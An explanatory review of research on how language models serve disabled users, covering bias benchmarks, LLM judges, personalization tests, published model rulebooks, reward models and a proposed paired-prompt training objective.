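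Software scored the answers of 21 models in three ways. In each pair of answers, the one that involved a disability counted as worse if it scored at least 5% lower than the other.

| Measure | What it scores | Pairs scored worse, by model |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | Positive and negative words | 50% to 62% |
| Regard | How favorably the text portrays people | 47% to 61% |
| LLM judge | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity | 23% to 57% |

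The LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, was Qwen2.5-72B. Tone worsened most often when the question mentioned a hearing impairment (67% of pairs), and the judge's scores fell most often when it mentioned a speech impairment (48%).

These numbers look worse than they are. If the scores varied only at random and seldom tied, nearly half of all pairs would come out worse. Panda and colleagues don't count the pairs that came out better, so a result of 50% could mean that the disability made no difference to tone. The result also depends on how much worse a score must be to count. In a check on one Llama model, 85% of pairs were at least 1% worse, 58% were at least 5% worse, and 12% were at least 20% worse.

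A simple control would be to ask each neutral question twice and count how often the second answer scored "worse" than the first. Only a rate above this baseline would need explaining.

The judge's average scores do fall for every model, and the individual mistakes are convincing because they are obvious without a statistical test. Models suggested screen readers to people with hearing impairments and captions to people with visual impairments. One invented a credit card program for people with mental health conditions.

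Three human annotators graded 1,200 answers to check the judge. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84, and they agreed with each other far more than DisaBench's annotators did. This higher agreement doesn't make AccessEval the better test. Deciding whether an answer is complete is easier than deciding whether it is pitying, and Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they share a misunderstanding. AccessEval doesn't report whether any of its three annotators was disabled.

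### Is a gloomier answer worse?

VADER adds up the positive and negative words in a text, which makes it a poor measure of how a model treats disabled people. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) reports that putting a clinical term such as "hearing loss" into a sentence lowered its VADER score by an average of 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. A good answer for someone with a hearing impairment will probably mention the impairment several times, and VADER may score it lower because of those mentions.

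Bad news can also be useful. Someone who uses a wheelchair needs to know that some cruise ships anchor offshore and take passengers to land in small boats, which may not accept wheelchairs. A cheerful answer that left this out would score better on tone but might leave them stuck on board. Travel and hospitality had the largest tone gap of AccessEval's six subjects, at 66% of pairs, and warnings like this could be part of the reason.

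An answer can be different without being worse, as with the disclosure gap in advice to autistic users. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

They propose a pair of measures instead. Difference awareness is the share of cases calling for different treatment in which the model provides it. Contextual awareness is, roughly, the share of the model's distinctions that the situation called for. Suppose a wheelchair user asks 100 questions where the wheelchair matters, such as the one about the cruise, and 100 where it doesn't, such as how to read a sales chart:

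| Assistant | Adapts when it should | Adapts when it shouldn't | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts every answer | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Adapts selectively | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the wheelchair | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

A test that penalized every difference would rank the last assistant first.

Models can recognize relevant differences better than their usual answers suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether group membership mattered to a question and then answer it. This two-step method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers suggest that models otherwise default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. However, giving a model the right answer to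 the first step didn't always improve its final decision. The questions mostly concern race and culture, and some of the "correct" answers, such as those on affirmative action, are politically disputed.

### Who general advice leaves out

Models can also fail disabled people when answering someone who hasn't mentioned having a disability. If a hospital manager asks how to make the building accessible, a model may suggest ramps, large print and sign language interpreters but leave out what a patient with a severe stammer needs, such as a way to book appointments without a phone call.

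Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models 35 general questions of this kind and counted how many of nine disability categories each answer covered. The average ranged from 3.9 categories for a small Qwen model to 5.7 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 covered vision in 91% of its answers, mobility in 89% and hearing in 80%, but genetic and developmental conditions in only 40% and speech in 26%. No model covered speech in more than 34% of its answers.

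Detailed answers were even rarer. GPT-4.1 got the top score for depth in 34% of its answers about vision. None of the 17 models ever got that score for answers about genetic and developmental conditions, such as Down syndrome.

A prompt that listed all nine categories raised coverage in four mid-sized models by 3 to 5 percentage points. That is surprisingly little, but answers were limited to 512 tokens, or roughly 40 words per category. An answer that covered every category would be thin, and many people asking about a hospital entrance would rather have good advice about doors than a brief mention of everything.

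GPT-4.1's first place also calls for some caution because the model wrote the original pool of questions and graded the answers. A second judge mostly agreed with its coverage labels (kappa 0.71). The neglect of speech is so consistent across models that a biased judge is unlikely to explain it.

### Too cheerful to be true

When models write social media posts as disabled people, the posts are almost always upbeat. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral each write 360 posts as someone with a disability, such as blindness, autism or depression. VADER, a sentiment analysis tool, scored 96% to nearly 100% of each model's posts as positive. It scored 53% of about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people as negative. The models wrote about journeys, gratitude and inclusion, while the Reddit users wrote about pain,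 doctors, jobs and money.

Part of that gap comes from the setting. The prompts asked the models to introduce themselves, while people often post on support forums because something has gone wrong. About one in six of the Reddit posts came from a forum about depression.

A fairer comparison is with posts the same models wrote as a person with no stated disability. Those were almost all positive too, but they used more words about careers, adventure and food, while the "disabled" posts used more words about struggle, strength and advocacy. The prompts explain some of this difference, since one in six asked about experiences of disability, but the others asked only about things like the day's activities. These models are old, and current ones may write differently.

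AccessEval's tone measure would have scored the cheerful posts favorably. An AI career adviser that relied on the same image of a blind user might talk warmly about resilience without asking what job they wanted.

### Can a model judge personalization?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use LLM judges to decide whether an assistant has used personal information well. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests these judges on 403 scenarios in which a user's earlier statements should or shouldn't affect a later answer. In one, a user first wants only online events and later says a mix of online and in-person is fine. Each scenario has a correct answer and one with a deliberate error, and the judge must say whether an answer uses the history correctly, too little or too much.

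On 100 of these scenarios, the results for people and for the best-scoring judge with published figures, Kimi K2.5, were:

| | People | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught too little use of personal information | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| Caught too much | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Wrongly faulted a correct answer | 5.5% | 26.0% |

Judges also mistook ignoring relevant information for using too much of it. Across all five judges tested, this happened with 26.6% of the answers that ignored relevant information. In a disability test, if an assistant recommended a restaurant with steps to a wheelchair user, such a judge might mark the answer as giving the wheelchair too much weight. A developer who trusted that verdict would make the assistant even more likely to ignore the wheelchair.

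Pointing out the relevant parts of the conversation hardly helped, so the hard part was deciding what that information meant for the answer. Judges picked the correct answer 89% of the time when they compared two side by side, but when they scored each answer separately, they gave the correct one a higher score in only 63% of pairs.

None of the scenarios was designed around disability, and newer judges may do better. But the judges in NDBench, a test of neurodivergent user profiles, also agreed poorly on stereotyping. People were unreliable too, missing almost half of the cases of overuse. However, they were reading about strangers, and users might notice more easily when an assistant brings up something about their own lives.

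### Designing a better test

A sound test would start with one ordinary question and change a single detail at a time, with the right response to each change decided in advance. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?", the versions might be:

| Added to the question | What should change |
|---|---|
| Nothing, asked a second time | Only random variation |
| "I'm left-handed." | Nothing that matters |
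| "I use a screen reader." | Form: no wide tables, same facts |
| "I use a wheelchair." | Substance: boarding, cabins, step-free ports |
| "I use a wheelchair. I've sorted out access, so just tell me about the food." | No access advice |

The first two rows show how much answers vary for no good reason. The last row tests whether the assistant follows a user's stated preference after learning about their disability. Neither DisaBench nor AccessEval measures this directly.

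An answer's format and content should be scored separately. Ordinary code can check for a table or count the words. For content, wheelchair users could list the facts that a useful answer must include, and a judge could check for each one. A single combined score would let good formatting make up for a missing warning. The test should also report how many answers improved, since a model that helps half of its disabled users and fails the other half would otherwise look the same as one that fails half and helps none.

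Judging harms such as pity still requires disabled raters, preferably several with the disability in question. Large panels are feasible. In *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), disabled people in the United States and India provided 3,200 ratings of online comments, with each person rating at most 20. Raters would need practice first. In *ABLEIST* (2025), an audit of hiring conversations, agreement among three authors was only 0.366 on a similar scale in their first round of labeling.

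Some raters should label the same answers twice, and the results should show how the panel split. If 12 of 20 blind raters find an answer patronizing and the other eight like it, the assistant should let users choose. A developer couldn't learn that from a single "harmful" label.

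## Training a model to adapt

When a test shows that a model advises autistic users to stay home, its developer can add an instruction to the prompt, as NDBench did for masking. But the instruction helps only in products that include it. Training changes the model itself. Developers usually begin by writing down how they want the model to behave.

### Written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it last rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. Under the Spec, models should also help people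 choose for themselves and should consider the circumstances of anyone affected.

Those last two aims can conflict, for example in advice to autistic users about going for drinks with coworkers. Worked examples could settle such conflicts. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

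OpenAI's position on stated preferences is clearer. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that every rule has a level of authority. Users can override defaults but not hard safety limits, so someone who asks for a roast should generally get one despite a default against abuse. By the same reasoning, a request for no tables should override any default layout. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the October version of the rulebook dropped most rules on style. That gives models more freedom to suit the reader, but less guidance on how to do it.

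Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority for its other guidance and training. Anthropic also thinks that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. Such explanations would help a model adapt to users with disabilities. For example, a model that had learned why masking can be harmful, rather than just a rule against advising it, might still advise it for a job interview.

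Anthropic warns that Claude may not live up to the constitution. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

### From a rule to a reward

Suppose the rule is "don't change social advice just because the user is autistic." A developer collects questions where the rule matters and has the model write several answers to each. People, or another model that has the rule in its prompt, then choose the better answers.

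The developer can train the assistant to imitate those answers directly. A common alternative is to train a reward model, which learns to give any answer a score, and then adjust the assistant to write answers that score highly. The usual formula turns two scores into a prediction about the raters:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The assistant therefore learns to suit the raters' tastes, which is a problem for blind users if none of the raters is blind.

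### A dataset of walking directions

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, tried to get around a shortage of blind raters. They built VL-GuideData, a set of photos, requests for directions and rated answers, in four stages:

1. They chose 1,152 clear photos taken from a pedestrian's viewpoint.
2. GPT-4o mini wrote requests that a blind person might make about each photo, such as how to enter a particular shop. Sighted people removed unsuitable ones, including "Look in the mirror". This left 4,979 requests.
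3. Vision-language models answered the requests, and eight blind or low-vision people rated a sample of the answers over two rounds.
4. The researchers turned those people's preferences into a template, had models write new answers that followed it, and asked 25 sighted people to rate about 2,100 of them.

The blind participants mostly found the original answers safe and possible to follow, but disliked how the answers presented information. They wanted a short overview followed by details, and preferred exact directions and distances to general warnings about cars. The template therefore has a one-sentence description of the scene, one or two obstacles, and steps such as turning toward 10 o'clock and walking three to five paces.

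In the second round, participants preferred answers in this format. They also preferred answers that a person had corrected, although they didn't know which ones those were. Like participants in the VisionPal diary study, they disagreed about how much detail answers should include.

The sighted raters couldn't say how frightening a route would feel to a blind person, so the researchers replaced some of the questions:

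| Blind participants judged | Sighted raters judged |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety, and whether the answer invented or repeated things |
| Whether they could act on the answer | Accuracy of directions and distances |
| Whether it had enough information | The same |
| Conciseness | The same |
| Overall quality | The same |

None of these criteria rewards an answer for admitting uncertainty, which is one of the nine behaviors that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues want from a visual assistant.

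### What training on the dataset achieved

Kim, An and colleagues used the data to train VL-Guide-S, which grades directions but doesn't write them. A developer could use its grades to train an assistant, but the researchers haven't done this, so nobody knows whether it would give blind people better directions.

The grader scored answers on several criteria in 4 to 11 hours, compared with 51 days for an earlier system, and matched human ratings more closely. However, the scores in its final training stage came from GPT-4o mini, which graded about 1,570 answers using criteria like those given to the sighted raters. VL-Guide-S therefore learned from a model used in place of sighted raters, who were themselves substituting for blind people.

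A smaller version of the grader agreed only weakly with the blind participants' own ratings. The researchers measured how consistently the two sets of scores put answers in the same order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, 0 no relationship and −1 opposite orders. Six of seven existing graders scored between −0.05 and 0.03. The seventh, BLIP-S, scored 0.101, and further training on 11,200 pairs of structured and unstructured answers raised this to only 0.103. At that level, the grader and the blind participants would put two answers in the same order only about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. On ordinary image captions rated by the general public, the same grader scored 0.54.

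The ratings are noisy because there were so few blind participants, so no grader could have matched them perfectly. But the result still gives developers little reason to trust such a grader to predict what blind people want.

### Can sighted raters substitute for blind ones?

Sighted raters are useful for checking facts in a photo, because a blind participant who hears that a door is at 2 o'clock can't tell from the photo that it is really at 10 o'clock. Such mistakes are common, partly because models sometimes give clock directions as if the clock face were laid over the picture. Models told to use only directions between 9 and 3 o'clock occasionally answered "8 o'clock", which would send a pedestrian backward.

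Sighted people are much less suited to judging whether an answer contains enough information. Someone looking at the photo already knows where the curb is and may not notice that the directions leave it out. The researchers dropped the question about fear because sighted people can't judge blind people's experience, but the same objection applies to the questions they kept. Asking about safety doesn't fully replace asking about fear, because a route across an empty parking lot may be safe but unnerving for someone with no wall or curb to follow.

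Sighted raters may also have valued completeness more than blind participants did. Among sighted raters, having enough information correlated at 0.85 with overall quality. That correlation is 0.33 in a separate chart, which seems to show the blind participants' scores because it includes a measure that only they used. If so, an assistant trained on the sighted ratings would put too much weight on completeness for blind users.

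The instructions for screening requests contain a more obvious mistake, which a blind colleague would probably have caught. Screeners were supposed to reject requests that depend on color or "auditory cues", on the grounds that blind people have difficulty perceiving them. But most blind people hear well, and one of the eight participants named audible pedestrian signals as his main navigation aid.

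Kim, An and colleagues didn't have blind and sighted people rate the same answers, so they didn't directly test whether sighted raters can substitute for blind ones. A developer could do this by asking 20 people from each group to judge whether the same 100 answers contain enough information. If sighted raters agreed with blind raters about as often as blind raters agreed with each other, the developer could use sighted raters for that question.

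### A reward model for memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has people judge answers to their own questions instead of using substitutes. The researchers collected 821 usable judgments from 87 people, who supplied past ChatGPT questions and facts about themselves. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with the person's memories and once without.

With ordinary instructions to use relevant memories, people preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42%, and otherwise had no preference. When the prompt encouraged more personalization, they preferred the personalized answer 35% of the time and the other answer 49%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures aren't representative of everyday use.

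Automatic graders chose personalized answers much more often than users did. On pairs where people had a clear preference, users chose the personalized answer 45% of the time, a GPT-5.2 judge 67%, and an existing reward model 81%. Training an assistant with either grader would probably make it mention remembered facts too often, like the assistant that kept bringing up the bottle cap.

In the researchers' own reward model, a language model analyzes some of the users' choices and proposes features that might explain them, such as how relevant the memories are or whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions. A simple statistical model then learns how much each feature matters. For new users, the reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for the best language-model judge. That may be close to the limit, because when people repeated comparisons three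 days after expressing a clear preference, they made the same choice only 74% of the time.

The features with the most weight were more headings and greater length. A reward based on them could push an assistant toward long answers, even for a user with ADHD who wants three lines. Relevant memories and justified assumptions also counted in an answer's favor, but the researchers had told participants to leave out sensitive information. The data probably includes few mentions of disabilities, so it can't show how people want an assistant to use that information.

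### RP-Reasoner and unstated needs

If a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to, an assistant should ignore that preference, but models often don't. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test built around such cases. For each stored preference, the model has to choose whether to ignore it, include it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the whole answer. When the right choice was to ignore a preference, people got it right 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38% and GPT-5 12%, even though the prompt told the models to consider whether the preference applied.

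RP-Reasoner, their proposed remedy, prompts a model to reason backward from the request. For each possible use of the preference, the model imagines how the user would have phrased the request if they wanted that, and ranks the options by how closely the imagined wording matches the real one. It also ranks them by how plausible each is given the user's history. The option with the lowest total wins. For the bedtime request, the ranks might be:

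| Use of the preference | Match with the wording | Fit with the user's history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Include it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Let it decide | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone who wanted a strong beat at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so the assistant suggests something quiet.

Across four models, RP-Reasoner improved the accuracy of decisions about individual preferences by 35% over the best alternative and made errors 26% less severe. Feng and colleagues also report that it fixed about 80% of the failures they collected from a commercial assistant. The improvement is smaller in their detailed results for those cases, where the ordinary model handled every preference correctly 48% of the time and RP-Reasoner did so 73% of the time. Reminding the ordinary model to judge relevance lowered its rate to 13%.

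RP-Reasoner works through prompts, but a developer could use its answers as training examples. RP-Reasoner would need an exception for access needs. A wheelchair user who asks "Where should I eat tonight?" may not mention steps because the assistant is supposed to remember that the user needs to avoid them. If RP-Reasoner treated the omission as evidence that steps didn't matter, it could recommend a restaurant the user can't enter.

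### Rewarding simpler words

Training can also change the wording of an answer. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, developed a method called Re-RIGHT to rewrite texts for people learning English, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. A small Qwen model writes eight versions of a passage, and training makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

- **Vocabulary:** how much the rewrite increases the share of words at or below the learner's level, leaving out names and common words such as "the".
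- **Meaning:** whether each original sentence and its rewrite imply each other. A pair gets 1 point if they do, 0.5 if only one implies the other, and 0 if neither does.
- **Coherence:** how natural the text seems to a larger model, with a small penalty for copying difficult words.

In the trained model's rewrites for the two easiest levels of English, 66.9% of the words counted were at or below the target level, compared with 59.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.4% for GPT-5.2. The trained model's rewrites also scored higher for preserving meaning. But training had rewarded the model for raising these same scores, and no learners tried the texts.

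In one published example, the original text describes pigeon photography as the invention of a German apothecary who also used pigeons to deliver medications. The simplified version calls him "a man named Julius Neubronner from Germany", so readers no longer learn why his pigeons carried medicine. A simplification with this kind of omission can still earn half a point under the scoring rule, because the original implies the shorter version. A rewritten lease that dropped the tenant's 14-day deadline could get half a point for the same reason.

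Re-RIGHT would apply most directly to a Deaf user who reads English as a second language and asks for plainer wording. For a dyslexic biology student, the vocabulary reward would wrongly encourage the model to replace "photosynthesis". A developer could instead reward shorter paragraphs and one step per sentence. The meaning reward would help both users if it also gave no credit for any rewrite that lost a deadline, number or condition.

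### A sketch of a paired-prompt objective

None of these methods directly trains a model to separate justified changes from stereotyped ones. The following sketch shows one way to do it, though nobody has tested it. The developer gives the model each question with and without a disclosure, then scores the answer to the version with the disclosure:

score = quality + requested form − 2 × unjustified change

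Each term runs from 0 to 1. Requested form is the share of the user's formatting requests that the answer follows. Unjustified change is the share of recommendations that differ from those given without the disclosure and aren't explained by the user's stated goals or limits. A blanket penalty would count every changed recommendation.

Suppose a tourist asks for five places to visit and says they use a wheelchair and can't manage steps. Two of the five places the model usually suggests have steps. Quality is the share of suggestions the tourist can use. Now suppose an autistic user asks whether to join coworkers for drinks, and the model usually advises going for an hour. For this question, any reasonable advice has a quality of 1, or 0.5 if it ignores a limit the user has stated. Neither user asks for a change of form, so the term for form is 0 in both examples.

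| The user adds | The model's answer | Blanket penalty | Unjustified changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I use a wheelchair and can't manage steps" | Replaces the two places with steps | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The same | Keeps all five places | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "I'm autistic" | Stay home | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| The same | Go for an hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "I'm autistic, and loud bars wear me out for days" | Suggest lunch instead | −1.0 | 1.0 |
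| The same | Go for an hour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the blanket penalty, the model would learn to send the wheelchair user to places with steps. The penalty works for the autistic user who says nothing more, but fails once that user explains what they find hard.

The narrower penalty has problems too. A model could avoid it by telling everyone to stay home, so the developer should compare each new answer with one the model gave before training. Answers also vary by chance. If a model advised declining any given invitation 15.5% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall rate without a disclosure, two answers to the same question would disagree 26% of the time (2 × 0.155 × 0.845), so the developer would need to compare several answers to each version of a question.

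The hardest part is deciding which changes are justified. The grader should look for a reason in the user's message, not in the model's explanation. Disabled people could decide in advance which changes each message justifies, much as contributors to DisaBench decided which categories of harm to include.

### Raters, privacy and simulated users

A large AI company could surely recruit more blind raters than the eight in Kim, An and colleagues' study. Only one of those eight was a woman, and seven were between 48 and 55. Kim, An and colleagues consider it impractical to recruit large numbers, but each participant earned only about $34 per session. At that rate, one session each for 100 people would cost $3,400. WebAIM also got 1,780 screen-reader users to answer its 2026 survey, though rating answers is more work than filling in a survey, and finding raters takes time and contacts. The company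 could save blind raters' time by having sighted people check the photos.

More funding would do less to solve the privacy problem. Participants in the memory study could edit their profiles before submitting them, and the researchers didn't upload full chat histories. Telling people to omit sensitive facts protected them further, but it removed the information a developer would need to train an assistant to handle disability well. A separate study could ask disabled volunteers for their access needs without collecting diagnoses or full chat histories. Even then, an unusual combination of needs might identify someone, so volunteers should be able to see and withdraw what they have shared. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also cautions that predicting someone would like a personalized answer doesn't mean they have consented to having their information stored.

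A model can simulate a thousand blind users without anyone having to recruit people or store their data. But the simulations may be inaccurate. Models asked to imagine color-blind vision often made the wrong kind of error, and the posts they wrote as disabled people were relentlessly cheerful. An assistant trained to please these simulated users could get better at serving them without becoming more useful to real users.

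Simulated users are safer to use when the right answer doesn't depend on their opinion. A model can write thousands of variations of "I use a screen reader, so no tables", and ordinary code can check whether the assistant's answers contain a table. People who use screen readers should judge whether the sentences that replace the table are pleasant to listen to.
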